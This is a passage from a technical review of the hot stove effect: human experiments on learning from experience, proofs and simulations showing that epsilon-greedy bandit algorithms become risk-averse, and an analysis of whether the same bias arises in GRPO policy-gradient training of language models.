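Seeing foregone payoffs doesn't always improve decisions, either. *You don't want to know what you're missing* (2010) studies tasks in which the choice that pays more now lowers what a person can earn later. In these tasks, information about the foregone reward makes the short-sighted choice more tempting and decisions worse. A test of the hot stove effect should therefore use options whose payoffs do not depend on earlier choices.

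### Rare events in decisions from experience

When people learn about a gamble by trying it, without being told the odds, they often choose as if rare outcomes were rarer than they are. Ido Erev and colleagues say this happens because people rely on small samples. If an outcome occurs one time in ten, a person who considers only the last six results has a 53% chance of not seeing it at all.

The effect of small samples can look like the hot stove effect or work against it, depending on whether the rare outcome is good or bad. If the rare outcome is a prize, both make the gamble less attractive. If it is the worst outcome, small samples make the gamble look better than it is, while the hot stove effect gives extra weight to the bad result that drove the person away.

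Fujikawa used three choices from an earlier experiment by Greg Barron and Erev to compare the two tendencies. For each choice, 42 students in Kyoto picked between two unmarked buttons 400 times and saw only the payoff of the button they clicked. Barron and Erev had 48 participants for each choice. The table shows how often participants picked the option with the higher expected payoff, which is listed first in each row.

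| Options | Barron and Erev | Fujikawa |
|---|---|---|
| 4 with probability 0.8, or 3 for certain | 63% | 48% |
| 4 with probability 0.2, or 3 with probability 0.25 | 51% | 55% |
| 32 with probability 0.1, or 3 for certain | 28% | 22% |

In the first row, the two tendencies push in opposite directions because the rare outcome is the 0. Barron and Erev's 63% suggests that small samples matter more, while Fujikawa takes the 48% in Kyoto as a sign that the two tendencies roughly cancel out. In the last row, both tendencies push people towards the sure 3, and most participants in both experiments chose it.

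This is indirect evidence. Both experiments hid the foregone payoffs, so the gap between 63% and 48% must come from something else, such as the participants or the order of the tasks. In addition, two of Fujikawa's 42 participants never clicked the 4-point gamble in the first choice, and three clicked it exactly once in 400 trials. The first two didn't explore, so they had no bad outcomes to learn from, but an average over all participants doesn't separate them from people who avoided the gamble after bad outcomes.

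### Watching what others choose

Toyokawa and Gaissmaier found that copying other people can weaken a shared bias rather than spread it, even when people see only what others chose and not what those choices earned.

Suppose someone has had bad luck with a gamble and would now choose it in 5% of rounds, while 30% of their group still gambles. If this person copies the group in a tenth of decisions, in proportion to what its members choose, their chance of gambling rises from 5% to 7.5%. Most of the group still prefers the sure option, but this person now tries the gamble 50% more often, and some of the new payoffs will correct their low estimate of its value. Once most of the group gambles, copying strengthens the preference for gambling. Very heavy copying removes the benefit, because the group can then get stuck on either option regardless of the payoffs.

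Toyokawa and Gaissmaier tested this online with 185 people who played alone and 400 who played in groups of two to eight, over 70 rounds. In three of the four tasks, a gamble was the best option. One such gamble paid 550 points with probability 0.3 and 50 otherwise, for an average of 200, while the safe option paid about 150. Players who gave more weight to the group's choices took more risk in all four tasks, including the fourth, where the gamble averaged only 101 points and was the worse choice.

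Participants copied only a little, with average copying weights of 8% to 12%, and in most cases the majority did not switch to the better gamble. They also had less bias to correct than the theory allows for. The measure α(β + 1), which has to exceed 2 before the simple learner described earlier prefers the safe option, averaged 0.8 among people who played alone and 1.1 among those in groups. This may be another reason the effect is hard to produce in the laboratory, since most people update too slowly to develop a preference for the safe option.

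In the three tasks with a good gamble, participants with a higher α(β + 1) did gamble less. Each one-unit increase was associated with roughly 60% lower odds of choosing the gamble. However, the researchers estimated α and β from the same choices they are meant to explain, so this correlation is weaker evidence than the effect of changing the feedback would be.

### Other explanations for the same choices

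Several explanations can fit the same record of choices. Firms take more or less risk depending on how well they have done, and researchers have usually attributed this to changes in their appetite for risk. Denrell (2008), in *Organizational Risk Taking*, shows that a model in which firms only avoid activities with poor past results can also produce the pattern. But if both explanations fit the record, it can't support the hot stove effect over its rivals either.

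The standard economic explanation for risk aversion is curved utility, where each extra point is worth less to a person than the one before. Such a person prefers a sure 1 point to an even chance of 0 or 2. If utility is the square root of the payoff, for example, the sure point has a utility of 1 and the gamble has an expected utility of about 0.71. This person would refuse the gamble without ever having tried it, and would still refuse it after learning the exact odds.

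Unequal learning is harder to distinguish because it also produces an estimate that is too low. Suppose a learner moves its estimate 30% of the way towards payoffs that are worse than expected, but only 10% of the way towards better ones. Its estimate of a gamble that pays +1 or −1 with equal probability then averages −0.5, however many payoffs it sees. The opposite imbalance can favour risk. In *Moderate confirmation bias enhances decision-making in groups of reinforcement-learning agents*, simulated learners give more weight to results that confirm their choices, and in small groups they behave like optimists.

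Recency, the tendency to give recent results more weight, is well documented. In a series of experiments on simple decisions involving chance, *Recency, Records and Recaps* (2014) found that a learning model with high recency explained behaviour better than three equilibrium concepts from game theory. But recency alone does not make a learner avoid a symmetric gamble. In equation (2), recency strengthens the hot stove effect, but a learner that sees every payoff still chooses the gamble 50% of the time.

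*Strategies in the multi-armed bandit* also reports that strategies with a bias towards repeating the previous choice fit most participants best. Someone may therefore avoid an option out of habit, without underestimating it. Asking people what they believe the option is worth, as Rich and Gureckis did by asking about the share of dangerous hives, helps distinguish habit from underestimation.

The tests that distinguish the hot stove effect from loss aversion and biased processing also separate most of these accounts. The table gives the predicted effect of each test on people's avoidance of a symmetric gamble.

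| Explanation | Foregone payoffs shown | Number of tries set in advance | Same amount added to every payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot stove effect | Disappears | Disappears | No change |
| Curved utility | Remains | Remains | Depends on the curve |
| Loss aversion | Remains | Remains | Disappears once no payoff is a loss |
| Stronger learning from bad surprises | Remains | Remains | No change |

*The Effect of Myopia and Loss Aversion on Risk Taking* (1997) used the last of these tests in an experiment with investors, and the result supported loss aversion. Participants accepted more risk when the experimenters raised all payoffs enough to eliminate losses. Those who received the most frequent feedback took the least risk and earned the least money. If missing information had been the main cause of their caution, more feedback should have made them take more risk. Both effects can evidently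 influence people, and their relative strength may differ between tasks.

### Predictions for any learner

The theory yields four predictions that an experimenter can check without knowing how the learner works inside.

1. Wider variation should reduce risk taking when the expected payoff stays the same. In equation (2), doubling the standard deviation from 1 to 2 cuts the share of gambles from 34% to 6.5%.

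2. Skew should matter most at the start. Given two gambles that are mirror images, a learner with little experience should prefer the one with the rare loss to the one with the rare gain. Later the order may reverse, so the experimenter has to record choices over time and not only at the end.

3. Foregone payoffs should raise risk taking. If the gamble is symmetric and worth the same as the safe option, a risk-neutral learner that sees them should become indifferent. Any avoidance that remains needs another explanation.

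4. Avoidance should be absent from the first choice and grow as the learner acts on its own results. Requiring more tries before it may choose freely should reduce the error. This test works best with a gamble that is slightly better than the safe option, because a greedy learner will reject an equally good one over even a tiny shortfall. A learner that averages all its payoffs keeps the benefit of the extra tries, whereas one that forgets old payoffs gradually loses it.

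## Risk attitudes of simple learning algorithms, and two corrections

Denrell's softmax learner is mainly a model of people. Computer scientists often use a simpler rule, epsilon-greedy, which keeps an average of each option's payoffs, usually picks the option with the highest average, and occasionally picks at random. Haupt and Narayanan (2022) proved in *Risk Preferences of Learning Algorithms* that this rule comes to avoid variable payoffs, although it isn't designed to. They also found two changes to the rule that prevent this.

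### Epsilon-greedy and its risk attitude

In round t, epsilon-greedy explores with probability εₜ, choosing uniformly at random among all the options. Otherwise it exploits, choosing the option with the highest average reward so far. With two options, the option with the higher average therefore has a propensity of 1 − εₜ/2 and the other εₜ/2. If εₜ is 0.1, these are 0.95 and 0.05.

Haupt and Narayanan classify an algorithm by how it chooses, in the long run, between options with the same expected payoff:

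- A risk-neutral algorithm chooses them all with equal probability.
- A risk-averse algorithm chooses a less risky option with higher probability than a riskier one. "Less risky" here means that anyone with the curved utility of a risk-averse person would prefer it.
- A perfectly risk-averse algorithm chooses the least risky option with a probability that approaches 1.

These definitions describe choices, not beliefs. They are stricter than the usual idea of risk neutrality, since someone who cares only about expected payoff could always choose the safe option when expected payoffs are equal. The probabilities are averages over many runs, so an algorithm that settles on the safe option in half its runs and the risky option in the other half counts as risk-neutral.

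Theorem 1 states that epsilon-greedy is perfectly risk-averse under three conditions.

1. The exploration rate εₜ falls to 0, but slowly enough that the sum ε₁ + ε₂ + … grows without limit. A rate of 1/t qualifies.
2. One option has a constant payoff, and no other option has a higher expected payoff.
3. The payoffs of every other option have a continuous distribution that is symmetric around its mean. The theorem also holds for a gamble that pays +1 or −1 with equal probability.

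The first condition is standard for this kind of algorithm. If the exploration rate stayed constant, the algorithm would keep making random choices forever. If the rate fell too fast, the algorithm might stop trying the best option before learning that it was the best.

### A walk that lingers below zero

Suppose the safe option pays 0 and the gamble pays +1 or −1 with equal probability. The safe option's average is always 0, so epsilon-greedy favours the gamble whenever the gamble's payoffs so far add up to more than 0. This total is a random walk that changes only when the algorithm tries the gamble, moving up or down by 1 each time.

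Every step is fair, but the total changes more often when it is above zero than when it is below. With ε fixed at 0.1, the algorithm tries the gamble in 95% of rounds when the total is above zero, and the next loss comes after 2.1 rounds on average. When the total is below zero, the algorithm tries the gamble in only 5% of rounds, and the next win comes after 40 rounds on average. The total is therefore below zero most of the time.

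*On occupation times of one-dimensional diffusions* (2019) contains a formula for a continuous version of this walk. The average share of time above zero is

s₋ / (s₊ + s₋)

where s₊ and s₋ are the standard deviations of the total's movement per round when it is above and below zero. For the ±1 gamble, the variance per round equals the propensity, so s₊ is √0.95, or 0.975, and s₋ is √0.05, or 0.224. The gamble then looks better than the safe option in only 18.7% of rounds, and the algorithm chooses it in about 22%. Reducing ε to 0.01 lowers the share of rounds in which the gamble looks better to 6.6%, and an ε of 0.001 lowers it to 2.2%. Less exploration thus makes the aversion stronger, and as ε approaches 0 it becomes perfect.

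Haupt and Narayanan's proof deals with an exploration rate that falls over time. They first show that the time since the total last crossed zero eventually exceeds any fixed number of rounds. They then consider which side of zero the total is likely to be on during such a long stretch. To stay above zero for 100 rounds, the total must take nearly 100 fair steps without falling back to zero. The probability that a fair walk stays on one side for n steps is about 1/√(πn), which is 5.6% for 100 steps and 0.56% for 10,000.

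The total stays below zero much more easily, because it hardly moves there. With an exploration rate of 1/t, the algorithm has a 95% chance of never trying an unfavoured gamble in the 100 rounds after round 1,000. Long stretches on one side of zero are therefore almost always below it.

### Beyond the conditions of the theorem

Haupt and Narayanan's simulations suggest that the aversion extends beyond the cases their theorem covers. All of them except some tests of reweighting use an exploration rate of 1/t, with 100 runs each. When epsilon-greedy had to choose among a constant payoff of 0, payoffs spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5, and payoffs spread evenly between −1 and 1, it quickly came to choose only the constant. It also preferred a constant payoff of 0.5 to payoffs spread between −1 and 2 with the same mean, and a safe payoff of 10 to payoffs from a lopsided exponential distribution.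 Haupt and Narayanan describe the exponential distribution as having a rate of 10, which would make its mean 0.1, but the comparison only makes sense if its mean was also 10.

When every option's payoff varied, epsilon-greedy was only partly risk-averse. Among payoffs spread over ±0.25, ±0.5 and ±1, it chose the narrowest range most often and the widest least often, but it kept choosing the wider ones. A less risky option that varies can also give low payoffs early on, and the algorithm then chooses it less often and favours a riskier one.

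The variation can also come from noise in measuring the payoff. Haupt and Narayanan (2026), in *Algorithmic Risk Aversion and Recommendation-Mediated Demand*, apply the theorem to online platforms, where an algorithm learns from noisy signals of how well a product suits its buyers. If a platform can measure suitability more accurately for its own brand, epsilon-greedy will favour that brand over an equally suitable rival. They also suggest that a lender using such an algorithm could reject applicants from groups with more variable credit histories, even if those applicants are as likely to repay as others.

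### When the risky option is better

Avoiding a gamble lowers the expected payoff only if the gamble is better on average than the safe option. Epsilon-greedy eventually finds the better option under the first condition of Theorem 1. Unlike the softmax learner, it averages all its past payoffs and never stops exploring.

This correction can be very slow. Haupt and Narayanan simulated a choice between a constant payoff of 0 and a random payoff spread evenly between −1 and 1.2, which averages 0.1. After 1,000 rounds, epsilon-greedy still chose the constant payoff more than half the time.

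The exploration rate explains why. At a rate of 1/t, an algorithm that never favours the gamble tries it about 3.7 times in the first 1,000 rounds and 7.2 times in the first million. It takes about 40 tries to reduce the standard error of the gamble's average payoff to 0.1, the size of its advantage. Exploration alone would take more than 10³⁴ rounds to produce 40 tries, compared with 800 rounds if ε stayed at 0.1. Many runs recover much sooner, because one good payoff can raise a low average above zero. But a run that begins with several bad payoffs may not recover in any realistic amount of time, even though the aversion is "transient" in the mathematical sense that it eventually ends.

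### Dividing payoffs by propensity

The total moves too rarely when it is below zero, so one remedy is to make those rare steps larger. Propensity reweighting does this by giving more weight to the outcomes of options the algorithm was less likely to choose.

Suppose the algorithm divides each payoff by pᶜ, where p is the propensity at the time and c sets the strength of the correction. In each round, the total moves by payoff/pᶜ with probability p and otherwise stays where it is. If the gamble has a mean of 0 and a variance of σ², the total's variance per round is

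p · σ² / p²ᶜ = σ² · p¹⁻²ᶜ  (3)

The table applies equation (3) to a gamble with a variance of 1, holding ε fixed at 0.1. The last column uses the formula for the time a walk spends above zero.

| c | Weight of a payoff at propensity 0.05 | Weight at 0.95 | Variance per round at 0.05 | Variance per round at 0.95 | Rounds in which the gamble looks better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no correction) | 1 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 18.7% |
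| 1/2 | 4.47 | 1.03 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 20 | 1.05 | 20 | 1.05 | 81.3% |

Without a correction, the algorithm is risk-averse. With c = 1/2, the total moves equally fast on both sides of zero, and the algorithm is risk-neutral. With c = 1, the total moves much faster below zero than above it, so it spends most of its time above zero and the algorithm is risk-seeking.

Haupt and Narayanan's first correction, Reweighted epsilon-greedy, uses c = 1/2. By Theorem 2, it is risk-neutral when there are two options, both with a mean of 0 and one of them constant, and the algorithm explores enough. In the proof, the variance per round is constant, so the total eventually follows a bell curve centred on 0 and is above 0 half the time.

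Setting c = 1 divides each payoff by the full propensity, which is the standard way to remove the bias that comes from uneven sampling. Researchers have also tried this in language-model training. An option tried with probability p then adds p · (payoff/p) to the total on average, which is its expected payoff whatever the propensity. Surprisingly, the algorithm still favored risk despite these unbiased estimates. When Haupt and Narayanan simulated it with a constant 0 against payoffs spread between −1 and 1, it chose the variable option most of the time.

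(Their formula divides the weighted sum by the number of tries, whereas an exactly unbiased estimate divides it by the number of rounds. Here the difference doesn't matter, because only the sign of the sum decides whether the gamble beats a payoff of 0.)

This happens because a greedy choice depends on whether an estimate is above or below its rival, while unbiasedness concerns the estimate's average. Every step is fair, so the gamble's total averages 0 across many runs for every value of c, but c changes the shape of the total's distribution. With no correction, the total is slightly below zero in most runs and far above zero in a few, whereas with c = 1 it is slightly above zero in most runs and far below zero in a few.

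When the algorithm tries an unfavoured gamble and wins, the win counts as 20 and can push the total far above zero. Each later loss then counts as only 1.05, so the total takes a long time to fall back. A loss on an unfavoured gamble also counts as 20, but so does the next win, which can cancel the loss at once.

### What reweighting requires

Theorem 2 gives the exploration rate as t raised to the power 1/2 + κ, with κ between 0 and 1/2. This must be a misprint, because the rate is a probability and this formula exceeds 1 from the second round on. Proposition 2 in the same paper has the exponent −1/2 + κ, and the simulations use −0.49. The 2026 version has the same misprint.

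With the corrected exponent, the algorithm has to explore much more often than at a rate of 1/t. If it favours the safe option throughout rounds 1,000 to 2,000, it will try the gamble about 14 times in those rounds when it explores at a rate of t to the power −0.49. At a rate of 1/t, it has a 71% chance of not trying the gamble at all. Equation (3) still holds at 1/t, but nearly all of the variance comes from a few enormous steps that most runs never take. In Haupt and Narayanan's simulation, Reweighted epsilon-greedy with a rate of 1/t favoured the safe option.

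They also restrict the theorem to two options. When they added a third option that always pays −1, the reweighted algorithm chose the safe option more often than the risky one. Equation (3) doesn't explain this result, because the third option never has the best record and doesn't change the risky option's variance per round.

The equation predicts a different failure, caused by the optimizer's curse, when three options are tied. If one option is constant and the other two are equally risky, the constant option has the best record only when both risky options have totals below zero. This happens about one time in four, so the algorithm chooses the constant option less than a third of the time.

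Reweighting can also distort comparisons between options whose payoffs are not centred on 0. With c = 1/2, a constant payoff of 0.5 counts as 2.24 at a propensity of 0.05 but as 0.51 at a propensity of 0.95, so a rarely chosen option looks better than it is, or worse if the payoff is −0.5. Adding the same amount to every payoff can therefore change what the reweighted algorithm chooses, but not what ordinary epsilon-greedy chooses. Haupt and Narayanan found neutral behaviour in a simulation with two options that both averaged 0.5, but their proof doesn't cover that case.

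### A bonus for rarely tried options

Their second correction, Optimistic epsilon-greedy, leaves the payoffs alone and adds a bonus to each option's average:

score = average payoff + ρ · √(log t / N)  (4)

N is the number of times the algorithm has tried the option, and ρ sets the size of the bonus. Untried options get an infinite score. In its exploitation rounds, the algorithm works like UCB1.

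Suppose the safe option always pays 0, and after 1,000 rounds the algorithm has tried the gamble 10 times and the safe option 990 times. With ρ = 2, the gamble's bonus is 1.66 and the safe option's is 0.17. Even if the gamble has lost 1 point on all ten tries, its score of 0.66 is higher than the safe option's 0.17, so the algorithm tries it again. With ρ = 0.02, the bonuses are 0.017 and 0.002, and an average payoff of −0.02 is enough to make the gamble score lower than the safe option.

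Theorem 3 states that Optimistic epsilon-greedy is risk-neutral if ρ is above some threshold and the exploration rate falls to 0. The theorem covers any number of tied options and does not require payoffs to be centred on 0. In simulations, the algorithm was close to risk-neutral with ρ = 2 but still avoided the risky option with ρ = 0.02.

The bonus works because it eventually outweighs luck. After N tries, the typical error in an option's average is σ/√N, and the bonus is larger by a factor of ρ√(log t)/σ, which grows without limit. Differences between bonuses therefore come to determine the choice, and tied options have equal bonuses only when the algorithm has tried them equally often. In terms of the walk, Haupt and Narayanan describe optimism as a drift towards zero.

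Optimism makes the choices risk-neutral but leaves some of the downward bias that Nie and colleagues found in the estimates. Full propensity weighting removes that bias but leaves the choices skewed towards risk. Whether a correction works therefore depends on whether the aim is accurate estimates or risk-neutral choices.

### Ties under upper-confidence-bound methods and Thompson sampling

Theorem 3 builds on a result about upper-confidence-bound (UCB) methods, the family that includes UCB1. In *A Closer Look at the Worst-case Behavior of Multi-armed Bandit Algorithms*, Kalvit and Zeevi (2021) proved that when several options tie for best, UCB with a large enough bonus divides its choices evenly among them, whatever their variances. With two options, it does so even when one is slightly better, which after 10,000 rounds means a difference well below 0.03 for payoffs between 0 and 1.

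The even split emerges slowly. The typical deviation from it shrinks in proportion to √(log log n / log n), where n is the number of rounds. This expression falls only from 0.49 at 10,000 rounds to 0.44 at a million.

Optimism can produce risk seeking as well as neutrality, depending on how the bonus is designed. Some versions of UCB scale the bonus by each option's estimated standard deviation, so the more variable option gets a larger one. *Allocation Stability and Wald Inference under Variance-Aware UCB* (Fan, Han and colleagues, 2024) shows that when the better option is much steadier and its advantage is small enough, such a method can end up almost always choosing the noisier, slightly worse option.

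Thompson sampling explores by keeping a probability distribution for each option's expected payoff, drawing one value at random from each distribution, and choosing the option with the highest draw. An option tried only a few times has a wide distribution, so it occasionally produces the highest draw even if its record is poor.

When options are tied, Thompson sampling does not always settle on an even split. Kalvit and Zeevi proved this for two options that always pay 1. If the algorithm has tried them n₁ and n₂ times, it chooses the first with probability (n₁ + 1)/(n₁ + n₂ + 2), so each use of an option makes it more likely to be chosen again. Over many runs, the first option's final share is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%. If both options always pay 0, the tendency reverses and the split becomes even. Since these payoffs never vary, an uneven split in a single run is not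 evidence of risk aversion or bad luck.

*Diffusion Approximations for Thompson Sampling in the Small Gap Regime* (Fan and Glynn, 2021) found that the shares also follow a random process when options are nearly tied. Kalvit and Zeevi saw the same instability when they simulated a choice between a sure 0.5 and a gamble that pays 0 or 1 with equal probability. Across 20,000 runs of 10,000 rounds each, the sure option's share under Thompson sampling varied widely.

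The conditions for the hot stove effect are still present. *Weak Signal Asymptotics for Sequentially Randomized Experiments* (2021) derives equations for a class of algorithms that includes Thompson sampling and a form of softmax choice. In all of them, the variance added to an option's total each round is proportional to the probability of choosing that option, as it is for uncorrected epsilon-greedy.

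Han (2026), in *Thompson sampling*, also found that the averages of tied options tend to fall below the true value. The median average is 0.22 standard errors below it with two tied options and 0.37 below with six. But Han assumes that all options are equally noisy, and Kalvit and Zeevi's theorem on Thompson sampling covers only options with identical payoffs, so neither result shows whether Thompson sampling favours the safer of two tied options.

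## Does the argument apply to policy-gradient training of language models?

Developers do not train language models with epsilon-greedy, UCB or Thompson sampling. They use policy-gradient methods such as GRPO, which keep no running average for each option and never compare averages to pick a winner. The hot stove argument depends on such averages. For a language model it would run like this:

1. After an option does badly, the model tries it less.
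2. An option that the model no longer tries produces no results that could correct the error.
3. Risky options are more likely than safe ones to do badly at the start.
4. The model therefore ends up undervaluing risky options.

Each premise holds in part for GRPO, but the conclusion does not follow because the plain policy-gradient update weights good and bad luck equally. Group normalisation makes the weighting unequal, and the resulting error depends on how often a gamble wins rather than on how much its payoff varies.

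### What a model without value estimates can misjudge

Since GRPO stores no estimate of an option's value, the claim that a model misjudges an option has to refer to something else.

The model's choices are the most direct evidence. If a gamble is worth more on average than the safe option and the model rarely takes it, the model acts as if the gamble were worth less. But the choices reveal little about the size of the error, because a model can avoid an option almost completely over a tiny difference in worth. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) analyses training with a KL anchor of strength β. If each prompt has its own adjustable parameter, training settles where the log-odds of taking an option, log(h/(1 − h)) for probability h, have moved by the gap in expected payoff divided by β. With β = 0.001, a gap of only 0.005 moves the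 log-odds by 5, which is enough to reduce an option from 50% of attempts to 0.7%.

PPO's critic does store estimates, and it learns only from text the policy produces. Once the policy stops calling a tool, the critic gets no new examples of what follows a call, so if it underestimates the reward after a call, the error can persist, much as it does in Denrell's learners. Depending on the settings, PPO may also use that low estimate to give a tool call a lower score before the final result is known.

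The third place to look for misjudgment is what the model says or represents about the option. Outcome-based training rewards good choices but does not train answers to questions like "how often does this tool work?" In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) found that models which had stopped giving the true answer on a logic task still represented it internally. A model may therefore avoid a tool without holding any false belief about it. Unless someone has also checked the model's beliefs, saying that a GRPO-trained model "undervalues" an option can only mean that it chooses the option less often than the payoffs justify.

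### Risk needs graded payoffs

Much outcome-based training gives a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, so an option's success rate determines its whole reward distribution. If editing by hand and using the refactoring tool each fix half of all bugs, both get a reward of 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, so neither is riskier. Under pass/fail rewards, a model can still wrongly abandon a tool after bad luck, but it can't have a preference for more or less variable rewards with the same average, because options with the same average reward also have the same variance.

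Such a preference needs at least three possible payoffs, or a sure payoff between success and failure. Training supplies these in several ways:

- **Abstention.** A common rule pays 1 for a correct answer, −λ for a wrong one and 0 for "I don't know". With λ = 1, answering a question that the model gets right half the time is the even gamble from earlier sections, and abstaining is the sure 0.
- **Partial credit.** If the reward is the share of tests passed, a cautious patch that always passes half of them pays a sure 0.5. A rewrite that passes all or none with equal probability has the same average.
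- **Costs.** A charge for each tool call or for long answers makes the cheap route's payoff different from both success and failure on the expensive one.

Two options can also have the same success rate but differ in how their results cluster. Suppose editing by hand works half the time on every bug, while the tool always works on half of the bugs and never on the others. In a group of attempts at one bug, the tool attempts then all succeed or all fail. Across all bugs, two tool attempts at the same bug both fail half the time, compared with a quarter of the time for two manual attempts. A single group therefore gives a noisier estimate of the tool's success rate. But if the model can tell which bugs suit the tool, it can learn to use the tool on those and edit the rest by hand, which will succeed more often than either method alone.

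### The average update ignores variation

GRPO compares each attempt only with other attempts at the same prompt, so if every attempt to fix a bug fails, training does not make the model less likely to use the tools it tried. GRPO therefore does not penalize options just because the model reserves them for difficult prompts.

Let h be the probability that the policy uses the tool on a given bug, n the number of attempts in the group, and x the log-odds of using the tool. Suppose GRPO subtracts the group mean but does not divide by the standard deviation. Bottman and Oblomkov derive the expected change in x in three steps.

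1. Raising x slightly increases the log-probability of choosing the tool in proportion to 1 − h, and decreases that of editing by hand in proportion to h.
2. GRPO weights each attempt's contribution by its advantage. Advantages in a group sum to zero, so the terms in h cancel, and the total push on x is simply the sum of the advantages of the tool attempts.
3. A group contains nh tool attempts on average. Each has an expected advantage of (1 − h)(n − 1)/n times the gap between the tool's expected reward and that of editing by hand.

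Multiplying these gives

expected push on x = (n − 1) · h(1 − h) · (μ_tool − μ_hand)  (5)

where μ is the expected reward of each option. In the earlier group where both tool attempts failed, the push was −0.75. But if the tool and manual editing both work half the time, the expected push is 0, because lucky groups push x up as much as unlucky ones push it down.

Variance does not appear in equation (5), so the average update is the same for a gamble on +100 or −100, a gamble on +1 or −1, and a sure 0. In this sense the update is risk-neutral. It differs from Denrell's averaging learner because it never mixes old payoffs with new ones. An unlucky group lowers x, but later groups do not have to outweigh a bad average before x can rise again.

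The model may still drop an option for results that the option did not cause. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that the change in how often outputs display any fixed trait, such as using the tool, equals a covariance:

change in the trait's frequency = Cov(ω, s)

Here s is 1 for outputs with the trait and 0 for the rest, and ω is the factor by which the update multiplies an output's probability. This is the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how a trait spreads under natural selection. A trait becomes more common whenever it tends to occur in outputs that training reinforces, whether or not the trait helped earn the reward. In a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each, Soubki and colleagues left a trait out of the reward but correlated it with quality. The trait became more common when the correlation was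 positive and less common when it was negative.

A coding agent could run into this problem if it uses the refactoring tool only after everything else has failed. Most attempts that include the tool would then fail, and training would discourage its use. This error would persist, but it would not be due to luck, and collecting more attempts of the same kind would not reveal it. To measure the hot stove effect, an experimenter has to assign the tool independently of how the attempt is going.

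### Options that have become rare

The factor h(1 − h) in equation (5) makes learning about rare options slow. With eight attempts and a tool that is better by 0.1, the expected push is 0.175 at h = 0.5, 0.033 at h = 0.05 and 0.0007 at h = 0.001. At h = 0.05, two groups in three contain no tool attempt, so they don't change x, though updates on other prompts may. If the push in each round equaled its average, the tool's share of attempts would take about 40 times as long to reach 50% from 0.1% as from 5%.

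Soubki and colleagues note that a trait that no output shows can become neither more nor less common, even if it would go with high reward, because its covariance term in the Price equation is zero. *Why2Speak* (2026) reports a practical example in a model that learns when to intervene. Prompts on which every attempt makes the same wrong decision produce little or no update, although learning would help most on those prompts.

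Noisy rewards do not get a policy out of this position. In *An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies*, Garg, Tosatto and colleagues (2022) consider a policy that has settled on the first of three options, worth 0, 0 and 1. Even when that option's payoffs fluctuate, the standard update is always zero, because raising or lowering the probability of an option the policy is certain to choose has no effect. When the policy is nearly certain, both the average update and its random variation are close to zero.

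However, a softmax policy never gives any option zero probability, so it can still try an avoided option and be corrected. *Small steps no more* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2025) proves that the simplest policy-gradient algorithm, which has one parameter per option and learns from one attempt at a time, never permanently stops trying other options. With probability 1, its policy converges on the best option, at any constant learning rate. Its steps shrink as the policy approaches certainty, so the combined probability of all other options cannot fall faster than in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of steps. The sum of these probabilities over all steps therefore grows without limit, and so does the number of times the algorithm tries those options.

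Even with this guarantee, the correction can take far too long, as it can with an exploration rate of 1/t in epsilon-greedy. Mei and colleagues also simulated four options with average payoffs of 0.2, 0.05, −0.1 and −0.4, using ten runs at each of four learning rates. At learning rates of 1 and 10, all runs found the best option quickly. At 100, one of the ten runs was still far from it after a million steps, and at 1,000, three were.

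Language-model training runs are much shorter than that. Bottman and Oblomkov, for example, sample eight attempts at each of 64 prompts per step, or 51,200 attempts in 100 steps. An option with a probability of one in 100,000 would turn up in about 40% of such runs, usually once. So the premise is right for practical purposes, even though the theorem contradicts it in the long run. The theorem also assumes that no two options have the same expected payoff, which excludes the comparison that defines risk aversion. Mei and colleagues expect the algorithm to work without that assumption but have not proved it.

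The KL anchor and the optimiser may give a rare option only limited protection. The KL anchor pulls the policy back towards the original model, but Che and colleagues show that this pull carries the same factor h(1 − h) as the reward. It equals β · h(1 − h) times the distance the log-odds have moved. For a policy that started at 50%, the pull is 0.14β at h = 0.05 and 0.007β at h = 0.001, so it weakens as the option becomes very rare. Most training uses the Adam optimiser, which enlarges the steps of weights whose recent gradients were small. This could offset some of the fading, but the same weights are also used for other prompts, where gradients may still be large.

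A language model can also neglect an option without a bad outcome, because the option was already rare when training began. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) reports that when correct solutions are improbable under the original model, training tends to reinforce that model's most confident answers instead, even if they are wrong. *Toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, a post by the research group Geodesic, describes the dynamics as "rich-get-richer". *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) identifies a related loss of diversity as a drawback of basic policy-gradient training. None of this is the hot stove effect, since the model never had an unlucky experience with the options it neglects. Distinguishing initial rarity from the hot stove effect requires a record of the option's probability and results over the whole run.

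### Lucky and unlucky runs

Even when updates average zero, individual runs drift away from their starting policy. Updates shrink as a policy gets close to always choosing the same option, so a run that drifts that far can stay there.

The following calculation is idealised. It covers one prompt and two options, with one attempt at a time, a baseline of 0 and small steps of size η. The safe option pays 0, and the gamble pays +1 or −1 with equal probability. When the policy takes the safe option, its reward equals the baseline and nothing changes. When it gambles, x moves by η(1 − h), up after a win and down after a loss. It gambles with probability h, so

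variance of the change in x per attempt = η² · h(1 − h)²  (6)

The variance, omitting the factor η², is 0.045 at h = 0.05, 0.125 at h = 0.5 and 0.002 at h = 0.95. The log-odds therefore follow a fair random walk that moves most in the middle and slows toward either end. When h is near 0, the policy rarely gambles, so it has few results to learn from. It gambles constantly when h is near 1, but each result barely changes a probability that is already so high.

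Epsilon-greedy ends up avoiding the gamble because its total moves slowly only when the gamble is not the preferred option. A policy-gradient learner can instead get stuck either choosing or avoiding the gamble, and in this calculation it is more likely to get stuck choosing it. The noise shrinks in proportion to h at the low end but to the square of 1 − h at the high end, so x has to travel only half as far up as down before it slows by the same amount. A fair random walk that starts one unit below an upper barrier and two units above a lower one reaches the upper barrier first two times in three. Eventually, then, about two thirds of runs would nearly always gamble and one third almost never would.

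GRPO reduces this asymmetry. When most attempts in a group take the risky option, their random outcomes shift the group mean, which adds noise to the comparison with the safe option. For groups of eight, the three variances above become 0.28, 0.88 and 0.05. The high end is still slower than the low end, so these conditions don't produce a general tendency towards caution.

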